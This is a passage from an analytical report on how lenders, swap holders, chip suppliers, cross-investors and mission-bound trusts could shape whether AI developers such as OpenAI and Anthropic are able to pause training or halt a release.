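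Suppose four in five companies that miss a payment are worth 100 if they continue, and the rest are worth 80. Liquidating any of them brings 50.

- A lender insured up to 80 settles for 90 with a strong company and 80 with a weak one. The swap never pays, so its fair price is zero, and the lender expects 88.
- A lender insured up to 100 collects 100 from a strong company and liquidates a weak one. The swap pays 50 one time in five, so its fair price is 10, and the lender expects 90 after paying it.

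The lender gains 2 by choosing the larger swap. The shareholders lose 8, because the lender takes everything from the strong companies. The economy loses 6, because one company in five closes even though it would be worth 30 more if it stayed open. A fair premium charges the lender for the liquidations it causes, but not for what it takes from shareholders.

Public disclosure of swap positions could reduce the problem, since a borrower could then hold its lender to a promise not to over-insure. In a short summary also titled *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem*, Bolton argues that taking votes away from every insured lender would go too far, because it would remove the benefit of moderate insurance along with the harm. Knowing only that a lender holds a swap is therefore of very little use to someone testing that lender, who also needs to know the size of the swap and what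 the company would be worth if it survived.

### Evidence from companies in distress

The early evidence came from individual cases. The British telecoms manufacturer Marconi failed to reach a deal in 2001–02 with a group of banks, some of which had bought swaps, and its shareholders lost almost everything. When the energy company Mirant entered bankruptcy in 2003 after failing to agree terms with its lenders, the judge unusually appointed a committee for shareholders because he thought the business might be worth more than its debts. The trucking company YRC restructured at the last minute, after the Teamsters union threatened to protest outside the offices of hedge funds that were allegedly holding out for swap payments. Bolton and Oehmke call this evidence anecdotal, and it is hard to know what uninsured lenders would have done in the same talks.

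In *Does the Tail Wag the Dog?*, Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang (2014) looked for the effect in 901 North American companies with swaps on their debt between 1997 and 2009. After trading in the swaps began, the estimated probability of bankruptcy more than tripled, from 0.14% to 0.47%, and credit ratings fell by about half a notch over two years. Nearly all the companies still avoided bankruptcy.

Traders may start dealing in swaps on companies they already expect to weaken, which would produce the same pattern without any empty creditors. To address this, the researchers used the amount of currency hedging by a company's banks to predict whether swaps traded on it. A bank that hedges one risk tends to hedge others, and its currency positions should have little to do with the health of any one borrower. The effect remained, and it was larger where more swaps were outstanding and where more of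 the contracts excluded restructuring, as the model predicts.

In *Do Empty Creditors Matter?*, Danis (2017) studied distressed exchange offers, in which a struggling company asks its bondholders to trade their bonds for something worth less. Participation was nearly 30 percentage points lower at companies with credit default swaps on their debt. Participation is closer to the model's mechanism than the bankruptcy rate is, because an insured bondholder's main choice is whether to accept such an offer.

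The effect also seems to depend on how much power the borrower's shareholders have. *Shareholder Bargaining Power and the Emergence of Empty Creditors* (Colonnello, Efing and Zucchi, 2019) combined a model with data on swap positions. It found that companies with powerful shareholders had more insurance written on their debt, and that swaps raised bankruptcy risk more at those companies. In the earlier example, shareholders strong enough to take two-thirds of the extra 30 would leave an uninsured lender with 60 instead of 65, so the lender would gain more from a swap. Anthropic's founders and SpaceX's Musk both have firm control, which may give their companies' lenders more reason than most to insure.

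Bedendo, Cathcart and El-Jahel (2016), however, compared American companies that restructured privately with others that went to court, and found no significant evidence that swaps pushed companies towards bankruptcy. These studies mostly look at whether a company had swaps written on it, or the total amount, and don't observe which lenders held both a loan and a swap. Together they make it likely that insurance sometimes prevents a deal, but they don't give a rate that could be applied to a developer financed by suppliers and private loans.

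### Windstream and Aurelius

The best-known dispute over an allegedly empty creditor concerned a deal that was more than two years old. In 2015 the American telecoms company Windstream moved much of its network into a separate company, now called Uniti, and leased it back. One of Windstream's bond agreements restricted such deals by the subsidiary that had issued the bonds. Windstream had its parent company sign the lease, so on paper the subsidiary was not leasing the network.

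In September 2017 the hedge fund Aurelius, which held more than a quarter of the bonds, declared that the 2015 deal had broken the agreement. Windstream asked other bondholders to waive any breach, and gave new bonds of the same series to investors who would support the waiver. In February 2019 a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, ruled for Aurelius. He found that the subsidiary had in substance leased back the network, and that the new bonds did not produce a valid waiver. He awarded Aurelius about $310 million plus interest. The ruling also put Windstream's other debts at risk of default, and the company filed for bankruptcy ten days later.

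Windstream said that Aurelius had attacked it to profit from credit default swaps. If Aurelius held swaps worth more than its bonds, it stood to gain from the bankruptcy. But the trial did not establish how large any swap position was, because the case depended on whether Windstream had broken its agreement. A bondholder with no swaps would have had the same right to sue.

How much harm the suit did is also disputed. Windstream had heavy debts and a shrinking traditional telephone business, so it might have failed anyway. But no other large bondholder had pressed the claim, and many had been willing to waive it. Windstream seems to be good evidence of what one determined bondholder can do with an old breach, but weaker evidence that insurance was the motive.

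An AI developer could face a similar problem if it broke a minor covenant while business was good and its lenders said nothing. If a pause later cut its revenue, an insured lender could raise the old breach when the developer was least able to repay. Getting a written waiver at the time of the breach would remove that possibility cheaply.

### SoftBank's three loans

Most of the detailed public information on borrowing to invest in AI developers concerns SoftBank. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI through its Vision Fund 2, and borrowed most of the money first. Three large loans followed within six months, and news reports have sometimes treated two of them as one.

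The first was a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term finance. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) names five lenders, gives a final repayment date of 25 March 2027, and lists the collateral as "None". The lenders therefore had a claim on SoftBank and its borrowing subsidiary but no special claim on the OpenAI shares. A pause at OpenAI could still have hurt SoftBank by making the loan harder to refinance. That risk has passed, because SoftBank drew $30 billion, repaid the last of it by 15 September, and cancelled the unused $10 billion, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026).

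The second was the two-year, $10 billion loan that SoftBank signed and guaranteed in August. Mint lists the arrangers as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Mizuho, Apollo and Sumitomo Mitsui. The borrower must post cash or repay early under certain conditions, such as a sharp fall in the value of OpenAI's preferred shares.

The third loan was for $11.87 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, reports that SoftBank began seeking it in August, a few weeks after signing the second loan, and originally wanted $10 billion. About 20 banks took part, and this loan also lasts two years, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). The second and third loans have the same length and target but are separate facilities. Observer lists both in SoftBank's borrowing for the same quarter and describes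 the larger one as a senior term loan. The two total almost $22 billion.

### Whether SoftBank pledged its OpenAI shares

Accounts of the August loan disagree on whether SoftBank pledged its OpenAI shares. The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026) and Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) both describe the stake as collateral. Observer reported in November that the loan refers to the value of OpenAI's preferred shares but is secured by cash, and that the shares "remain unpledged".

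Observer is probably right about the signed terms. Its account is later and more specific, and it contrasts this loan with another for which SoftBank did pledge shares. The August reports may have relied on the earlier negotiations, which Stanciuc described as involving pledged shares and a guarantee to cover any shortfall. SoftBank Group's slides, *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026), call the deal a "financing agreement using OpenAI shares", which fits either version. They refer readers to note 16 of the accompanying financial report for details, so that note is the first place to check.

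If the shares are unpledged, SoftBank's fund, not the lenders, keeps any voting or consent rights they carry. Even if SoftBank pledged them, a typical agreement would let the borrower keep voting them until it defaulted. The votes would also be worth little to a lender, since the OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors. A private consent right would be worth more, but it isn't known whether SoftBank has one or could transfer it to a lender.

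A default would probably unfold in steps. If OpenAI's value fell sharply, the borrower would have to add cash or repay the loan. If it did neither, the lenders could take the cash collateral and claim the rest from SoftBank under the guarantee. If SoftBank could not pay, the lenders would pursue its assets alongside its other creditors, and SoftBank might have to sell OpenAI shares, subject to any limits OpenAI places on transfers. It is not known whether a default on this loan would allow SoftBank's other lenders to demand repayment too.

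With the guarantee, SoftBank keeps its full exposure to OpenAI. Even without it, as in the first version of the loan, that exposure would have changed little. SoftBank's stake had a fair value of $99.6 billion at the end of September. A $10 billion non-recourse loan could have shifted at most $10 billion of losses to the lenders, about a tenth of the stake's value, and only once the pledged shares were worth less than the debt.

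SoftBank has reduced its exposure to other companies in ways that its OpenAI lenders would not accept. Its $25 billion loan against shares in the chip designer Arm is non-recourse. It sets such loans at roughly 20–40% of the shares' initial value, according to SoftBank Group's slides, so they limit its losses only after a very large fall. It has also raised $7.4 billion through prepaid forward contracts on its Intel shares. When Intel's price rose, SoftBank recorded a loss of about $2 billion on those contracts, as one would expect if it had sold some of the gains to the banks. A governance right over OpenAI backed by that kind of contract would need much closer examination than the August loan does.

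### What a pause at OpenAI would do to SoftBank's debt

No reported condition of the August loan refers to a pause in training. A pause could still lead to a call for cash if it lowered OpenAI's value far enough. OpenAI is private, so the lenders can't read its value from a daily share price, and published accounts of the loan don't explain how they measure a fall. The most likely trigger is a new funding round at a lower price. The effect of a pause could range from none, if it lasted two weeks and investors thought it sensible, to large, if it lasted many months before a planned fundraising.

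SoftBank could probably meet the call. Observer puts its cash position at about $32 billion at the end of September, though this includes investments and borrowing that SoftBank had not yet used. By SoftBank's own measure, its debt was 15.9% of the value of its holdings, below the normal limit of 25%.

The June figures in SoftBank's slides allow a rough test of a much worse outcome. Net debt was ¥10.8 trillion and holdings were ¥83.1 trillion, a ratio of 13%. SoftBank valued its OpenAI investment at $89.6 billion, or about ¥14.6 trillion. Writing that investment down to zero would have raised the ratio to about 16%. If AI development halted across the industry, the ratio would probably rise further, because Arm made up 60% of SoftBank's holdings and would likely lose value as well.

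SoftBank therefore has a reason to dislike a long pause, even though it would probably survive one. Its shares would lose value, as any unhedged investor's would, and because of the loan it might also have to find up to $10 billion in cash at a bad time. The guarantee keeps SoftBank exposed to a disaster at OpenAI, but it also makes a costly precaution harder for SoftBank to bear.

The lenders have mixed positions of their own. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui joined both the bridge loan and the August loan, and Semafor points out that SoftBank had bought part of the stake with money borrowed from many of the same lenders. A bank with several loans to SoftBank has more to lose if SoftBank fails, which normally makes it more patient. Anyone applying the test should add up all of a bank's loans and swaps before drawing a conclusion from either.

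### Debt on leased chips

Loans for chips involve a developer more directly than loans to its shareholders do. Typically, a special-purpose vehicle borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to the developer, whose rent repays the lenders. If the developer stops paying, the lenders can usually take the chips and lease or sell them to someone else.

Many equipment leases require the lessee to pay the full rent whatever happens, even if the equipment sits idle. Under such a clause, a developer could pause training without breaking the lease, but it would still owe the rent. It would default only if the pause left it unable to pay or made it break a separate promise, such as one about revenue or minimum cash.

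The rent on Broadcom's lease to an Anthropic subsidiary averages about $25 billion a year, or $2.1 billion a month. Anthropic could pay up to a third of the total rent in notes, which gives it some room before it would have to ask for more time. If it had issued all the notes that Broadcom has agreed to accept, the higher interest rate during a Breach Period would cost it another $1.7 billion a year. A lender or a developer's board should find out what starts that period and whether the parent company guarantees the subsidiary's rent.

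News reports have also described a $36 billion chip-lease financing for Anthropic. It may fund part of the Broadcom lease, so adding the two figures could count the same chips twice. Whether the lenders have any say over Anthropic depends on who borrows, who guarantees the rent, and what the lenders may do if Anthropic's business changes. Without those terms, we can't tell whether a pause could cause a breach.

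The value of repossessed chips matters as much as the contract. If one developer paused while its rivals kept buying chips, the lenders could probably lease its chips to someone else for a good price. But they might find few customers if a serious accident or a new law stopped large training runs everywhere.

In the earlier example, suppose the liquidation value falls from 50 to 20 while the business is still worth 80 if it continues. An uninsured lender would now accept 50, because it has more to lose from a failed negotiation. A lender insured up to 100 would still refuse every offer, and the value lost in liquidation would double from 30 to 60. Because a fully insured lender refuses in both cases, full insurance does the most damage when the whole industry stops at once.

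| Financing | Who owes the money | Could a pause breach a term? | Terms to establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoftBank's $40 billion bridge loan | SoftBank and a subsidiary | No, because SoftBank has repaid it | None |
| SoftBank's $10 billion loan of August 2026 | A borrower linked to Vision Fund 2, with SoftBank's guarantee | Not directly, but a sharp fall in OpenAI's value could require cash or early repayment | Size of the fall, method of valuation, links to other loans |
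| SoftBank's $11.87 billion loan of September 2026 | SoftBank | No reported link to OpenAI's decisions | Covenants |
| Broadcom's chip lease and notes | An Anthropic subsidiary | Possibly, through missed rent | What starts a Breach Period, any parent guarantee |
| Reported $36 billion chip-lease financing for Anthropic | Not known | Not known | Borrower, guarantor, covenants, overlap with Broadcom's lease |

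### Swaps on AI borrowers

A pause in training would not by itself trigger a credit default swap, but holding one can change how a lender responds when a borrower asks for help before any default.

SoftBank's lenders can buy this insurance. In April 2026 the swaps cost about 360 basis points a year, or 3.6% of the debt covered, according to The Paypers' *SoftBank seeks USD 10 bln OpenAI-backed loan*. The price had risen by about 10 basis points on news of the planned loan. Under the common assumption that creditors recover 40% of their money after a default, a price of 360 basis points implies a default risk of about 6% a year. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers also charge for bearing it.

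At that price, insuring the whole $10 billion would cost $360 million a year. The interest rate under discussion at the time was 425 basis points above a standard market rate, so full insurance would have used up about 85% of the lenders' extra return. That makes it unlikely that most of them are fully insured. This reasoning applies less to a lender that bought swaps earlier and more cheaply, or to one that would buy them only if it expected to profit from refusing a waiver.

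The amount of insurance a lender holds can determine whether it loses or gains from a default. A bank with $500 million of the loan would lose $300 million if SoftBank defaulted and creditors recovered 40%. Swaps on $500 million of debt would pay the bank $300 million, leaving it with no net loss apart from the cost of the insurance. Swaps on $1 billion would pay $600 million, so the bank would be $300 million better off after a default than if SoftBank had repaid it in full. If SoftBank asked for more time in the second case, it would be asking a lender that was net short.

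Such a lender would have power over SoftBank but only indirect influence over OpenAI. SoftBank paid the last instalment of its $30 billion investment in October, so its failure would no longer deprive OpenAI of that money, but it could still disrupt OpenAI's computing. Observer reports that subsidiaries of SB Energy, a SoftBank company, signed 20-year leases with an OpenAI affiliate in August for about 8 gigawatts of planned capacity.

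Swaps also trade on some of the companies that supply computing to AI developers, including Oracle and CoreWeave. Suppose a developer paused training and asked one of these suppliers to accept lower payments for six months. The supplier might be willing but need permission from its own lenders, some of whom might hold swaps on its debt. A developer with no insured lenders of its own could then be refused relief because of a swap it had no way to see. Tests of a developer's lenders should therefore include the lenders of any supplier it would have to ask for relief.

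## Testing partners and investors with interests elsewhere

Even an unhedged holder can lose its reason to protect a developer's value if it has more money at stake elsewhere. Hu and Black call the other asset a "related non-host asset", where the host is the company whose shares carry the votes. Stark's stake in MFS was one. AI developers' business partners have other kinds of related assets. Amazon sells computing to Anthropic, Google makes a competing model, and Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry.

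These interests don't always conflict with the developer's, since a supplier normally wants its customer to survive. But a calculation of net exposure should still include them, and for some partners the shares are the smallest item in it.

### Suppliers that buy shares in their customers

All seven companies that bought shares in Anthropic's $26 billion private placement supply Anthropic, directly or through others. AMD bought $2.5 billion of shares, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and TSMC $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* Google and Nvidia bought the other $20 billion. The prospectus, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*, shows that Google had already promised the money it put in, so only $16 billion of the total was new.

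The overlap between investors and suppliers has drawn complaints of circular financing because much of the money will return to the companies that invested it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO*. Anthropic's 10 November filing listed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The $26 billion placement would cover a little over four months of the payments due that year.

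For governance, the size of each partner's stake compared with its sales matters more than the circle. The table values Amazon's and Google's shares at the $83 offer price. The cloud figures are minimum payments from the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Broadcom figure is the total of its equipment leases, from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

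| Partner | Shares in Anthropic | Contracted sales to Anthropic | Sales per dollar of shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | About $160 billion | $110.0 billion | $0.69 |
| Google | About $150 billion | $121.3 billion | $0.81 |
| Microsoft | Up to $6 billion at cost | $44.9 billion | About $7.50 |
| Broadcom | $1 billion in the placement | $161.2 billion | About $160 |

The last column only ranks the partners because it shows sales, not profit. Amazon's cloud business has recently earned about 35 cents of operating profit per dollar of sales. At that margin, Anthropic's full contract minimum would earn Amazon roughly $38.5 billion by 2036. Amazon would lose the same amount if Anthropic's share price fell by 24%, or by about 13% if we include the shares Amazon could still receive for its notes. On this contract at least, Amazon therefore has more at stake as an owner than as a supplier.

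Amazon's accounts support the same conclusion. The company recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). That gain is about one and a half times the average yearly minimum under the cloud contract.

Broadcom is in the opposite position. If it kept only a tenth of the rent as profit, it would earn about $16 billion, or 16 times what it paid for its shares. A 24% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost it $240 million. But Broadcom would still suffer if Anthropic failed, because it has guaranteed debt that finances Anthropic's chips. Cape Fear Advisors found in the partners' filings that a special-purpose vehicle leasing Google-designed chips to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. This is probably the chip-lease financing that news reports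 put at $36 billion. Broadcom therefore has a strong reason to keep Anthropic solvent and renting chips, but very little reason to care whether Anthropic's shares trade at $83 or $60.

A supplier's attitude to a pause depends on which of its sales could fall. Because the cloud minimums are fixed, a short pause would cost Amazon only the sales above them. Training makes up a large part of those sales. At least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic also said that customers wanted more computing than it had, so during a pause it could probably move some idle training capacity to them. A long pause that led Anthropic to order fewer chips for 2029 would worry a supplier more.

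Outsiders can't do this calculation for every partner. Nvidia's chips reach Anthropic largely through cloud companies, and no filing gives Nvidia's total sales to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found that only four of the 18 relationships it counted were named on both sides. Akamai's filings name a contract worth about $11.6 billion that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't attribute to Akamai. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes differed by $15.7 billion. Anyone testing a partner should read both companies' filings and use a range of values.

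### Influence through supply, credit and delivery

A supplier can influence a developer by controlling how soon capacity arrives. Amazon's $15 billion credit facility for Anthropic may also tie funding to delivery. According to press accounts, the money becomes available when Anthropic meets capacity milestones, but Cape Fear Advisors interprets Amazon's quarterly report to mean that it becomes available as Amazon delivers the computing. If that is right, slow delivery would leave Anthropic short of both chips and cash. The facility ends in May 2029, 30 months after the listing, so a long delay could also prevent Anthropic from borrowing part of the money.

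The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models. Their customers produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and the fees Anthropic paid its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its pricing and could favour their own models, and that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming". If Anthropic withdrew a model for safety reasons, its sales partners would lose fees on it and could immediately promote a competitor's model to the same customers.

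The US Federal Trade Commission's staff had access to the private agreements. Their January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies obtained shares of the developers' revenue or equity, consultation rights, some control and exclusivity rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers also agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers.

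This is good evidence that influence can come from a contract, but the staff were studying competition. They didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law or report a case in which a partner had used its rights to change a safety decision. The agreements have since grown several times larger.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked a question closer to this one. It can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, and this can come from commercial arrangements as well as votes. It reached different answers for different partners:

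- In September 2024 it decided that it could not investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's British sales were too small and the companies' combined market share was too low. It did not need to decide whether Amazon had influence.
- In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
- In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not moved from there to control. It therefore had no new merger to review.

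The Microsoft decision shows that a partner can have real influence over a developer without electing its board. At the time, OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft's computing, although it had begun to use other suppliers. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of press reports on OpenAI's audited accounts.

The Google decision is now a weak guide because it predates Google's $30 billion of revenue-linked funding and most of its current cloud contract. The basis for the Amazon decision probably no longer holds, since Anthropic's worldwide revenue reached $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

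### Owners of several rival developers

Several holders have money in more than one developer.

| Holder | Stake in Anthropic | Other interests in AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 13.4% | Owns the developer of Gemini |
| Amazon | 14.6% | Agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and develops its own models |
| Microsoft | Up to $6 billion at cost | About 27% of OpenAI before later funding rounds |
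| Nvidia | Up to $20 billion at cost | Agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI |
| TSMC | $500 million | Its board approved up to $500 million for OpenAI |

Some financial investors have also backed more than one developer. Anthropic (2026) listed MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, among the investors in its May funding round, and MGX had earlier invested in OpenAI and xAI.

There is a case for investors owning stakes in rival developers. Developers may cut safety work because they fear that a rival will get ahead, and an investor that owns both has less to lose if the rival does. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) gives the argument a mathematical form, though its model is about teams and doesn't include shareholders. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows it down. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the chance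 that everyone avoids disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The authors call *e* enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. In the version where no team knows how capable anyone is, and capability varies over a range as wide as the safety scale, each of *n* teams chooses

safety = 1 / (*n* × *e*)

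up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and full enmity, the winner's system is safe half the time. With three teams, this falls to a third.

Owning part of a rival works like a reduction in *e*. If the people choosing each team's safety level got a tenth as much from a rival's safe win as from their own, *e* would be 0.9 and the chance of a safe outcome would rise from 50% to 56%. If they got half as much, the model gives full safety. Nobody has measured any of the inputs, so these figures are not forecasts. But the model suggests that a small cross-holding would do little, and that the effect depends on the incentives of the people who set safety levels.

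### What research on common ownership has found

Economists have studied whether companies compete less when the same investors own them, mainly by looking at prices. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that shared ownership raised American air fares by 3–7%. Part of the evidence came from the asset manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a competitor, which increased the overlap between airlines' owners for reasons unrelated to air fares.

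Other economists dispute the result. The usual measure of common ownership combines shareholders' stakes with the airlines' market shares, which can move with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, attributed the link between this measure and fares to the market shares and found no effect from ownership. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with each company maximising its own profit than with companies taking account of their shareholders' other investments.

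The mechanism is also disputed, because index funds rarely tell airlines what to charge. Antón, Ederer, Giné and colleagues (2023), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, proposed that common owners can weaken competition just by not pushing for executive pay that is closely tied to performance. They found that executives' pay depended less on their company's performance where competitors shared more owners, which would give them less reason to compete hard.

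Even if the airline result is right, it may not apply to a research race. In separate work, the same group found that common ownership was associated with more innovation where companies learned a lot from one another's discoveries, and with less where they mainly took one another's customers. AI developers do both, so shared investors could either speed up their research or slow it down.

The evidence on common ownership is too mixed, and too far from AI, to justify relying on it for safety. The shareholders in these studies also had votes, while most of the AI partners don't. A common owner that tried to arrange a slowdown between two developers might also break competition law.

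### When the holder favours its own product

An investor with small, equal stakes in every developer has no financial reason to favour one of them, but Google owns all of Gemini and 13.4% of Anthropic. If Anthropic's value falls by $1 billion, Google loses $134 million on its shares. It gains overall if more than $134 million of that lost value moves to Gemini. The threshold is somewhat higher in practice because Google would also sell less cloud computing to Anthropic, but Google could plausibly be net short in a failure that affected only Anthropic.

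An industry-wide halt would hurt Gemini, Google's Anthropic shares and its cloud business, so Google has a good reason to help prevent an accident that could cause one. Its interest in Anthropic's caution is harder to predict when that caution would probably cause a delay, because a delay at Anthropic gives Gemini time to win customers.

A partner may also put a developer's model into its own product before the safety checks are finished. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it ran with OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher described the test to the *New York Times* in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI did not stop it from running the test, and it was also trying to take search customers from Google. One incident can't show how common this is.

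Nvidia has a third kind of interest. It gains much more when all its customers buy more chips than when one customer beats another. Owning shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI may make Nvidia indifferent to who wins, but it doesn't give Nvidia a reason to want either to slow down. Cloud companies have a similar interest. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than half of about $2 trillion in cloud companies' future orders, according to figures from The Information cited in Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*. A long pause by both would hurt a supplier that had built data centres for them, even if it held no shares in either.

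Partners that serve several developers also learn about all of them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger in their model grew as teams learned more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut safety. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses, and perhaps when a large training run starts or stops. If one developer learned of another's progress through a common supplier, the race could become more dangerous, whatever stakes the supplier held.

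### Whether non-voting shares solve the problem

Anthropic's largest partners, including the buyers in the placement, hold shares without votes, so one could argue that the conflict hardly matters there. The lack of votes does remove one danger. Stark's strategy at M-Flex depended on votes, so Google could not use it to push through a deal that helped Gemini at Anthropic's expense.

Non-voting shares don't change the funding conditions or supply contracts, which partners can enforce without a shareholder vote. SpaceX can cancel its computing contract on 90 days' notice and does not need Anthropic shares to do so. The CMA's finding on Microsoft and OpenAI is the clearest evidence against the reply.

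Non-voting shares also weaken the hopeful argument about common ownership, which is that an investor with stakes in several developers might prefer them all to be careful. Without votes, the investor can't elect directors who agree. It could in principle act on that preference through the same contracts, for example if a cloud company agreed to suspend its revenue targets during a safety pause.

A partner's actual influence depends on how easily the developer could replace it. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so it has more choice than OpenAI had in 2019. Its partners also depend on it. Amazon has built a data-centre campus for Anthropic's models, and driving away such a large customer would be expensive.

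Having several suppliers helps a developer only when they want different things. If Amazon pressed Anthropic to release a model early to compete better with Gemini, Anthropic could turn to Google for computing. But if Anthropic wanted to halve its chip orders for two years, Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Broadcom would all lose sales, and Anthropic would have few other suppliers to ask for better terms. A board should therefore test its suppliers as a group as well as one at a time, by asking how a decision it may need to make would affect them.

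## Control given on purpose to people without an economic stake

OpenAI and Anthropic each let a separate body that is meant to put a public mission ahead of profit choose most or all of their directors. The companies argue that an owner with full financial exposure to the company may want to release a profitable model even when outsiders would bear most of the harm, so someone without that motive should have a say. The usual argument for shareholder voting counts against this arrangement, because people who own no shares don't lose money when they make a bad decision.

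Neither a trustee with no shares nor an investor who has hedged every share has any net exposure to the company. But the trustee has a duty to pursue a written purpose, and the investor does not. Shareholders can generally vote as selfishly as they like, and a fully hedged one has no reason to vote for anything except its other interests. The investor can also become net short without telling anyone, whereas a trustee who bet against the company would probably be breaching a duty.

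A trustee who has a mandate but no financial stake suffers for a bad judgment only if someone notices and acts, whereas a shareholder who votes badly loses money either way. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that a company can't fix this with incentive pay, because "benefit society" is too open-ended a goal to measure.

Trustees need the same check for related interests as any other holder, because someone with no shares in Anthropic could still own shares in Google or Nvidia.

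### The OpenAI Foundation

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. Under conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained in 2025, those directors must decide safety and security questions by considering only the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. This goes further than the duty of directors at an ordinary public benefit corporation, who must balance stockholders' interests with other interests.

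The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can require extra safeguards for a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend the company's board meetings and see the same information as its directors. No published right of an investor or partner at OpenAI or Anthropic gives such direct power over a release.

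Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation has a large economic stake. It held about 26% of OpenAI after the restructuring, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, though later funding rounds have diluted that stake. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If halting a release had cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would have lost about $13 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work.

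Unlike investors, the Foundation's directors can't keep that money, but they may still care how much the Foundation can give away. Its first spending commitment was $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. The stake gives the directors a reason not to stop the company over something trivial, but it also discourages them from making a necessary halt. The warrant adds to the reward for rapid growth.

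The overlap between the two boards is probably a bigger problem than the stake. After the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who was not on the company's board. People who appoint themselves to another board are unlikely to remove themselves from it, so the committee's power to halt a release matters more than the power to choose directors.

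These conditions could also change. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, according to *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz).

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

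Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds special Class T stock, which let it elect a growing number of directors over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It started with one seat out of five and can now elect and remove a majority of the board.

The trust is designed to have five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic said it wanted a structure to help directors balance profit against public benefit at "key junctures" where a decision would have consequences far beyond the company. Under the 2023 design, trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, so neither investors nor founders pick them. When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how the company develops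 and deploys AI.

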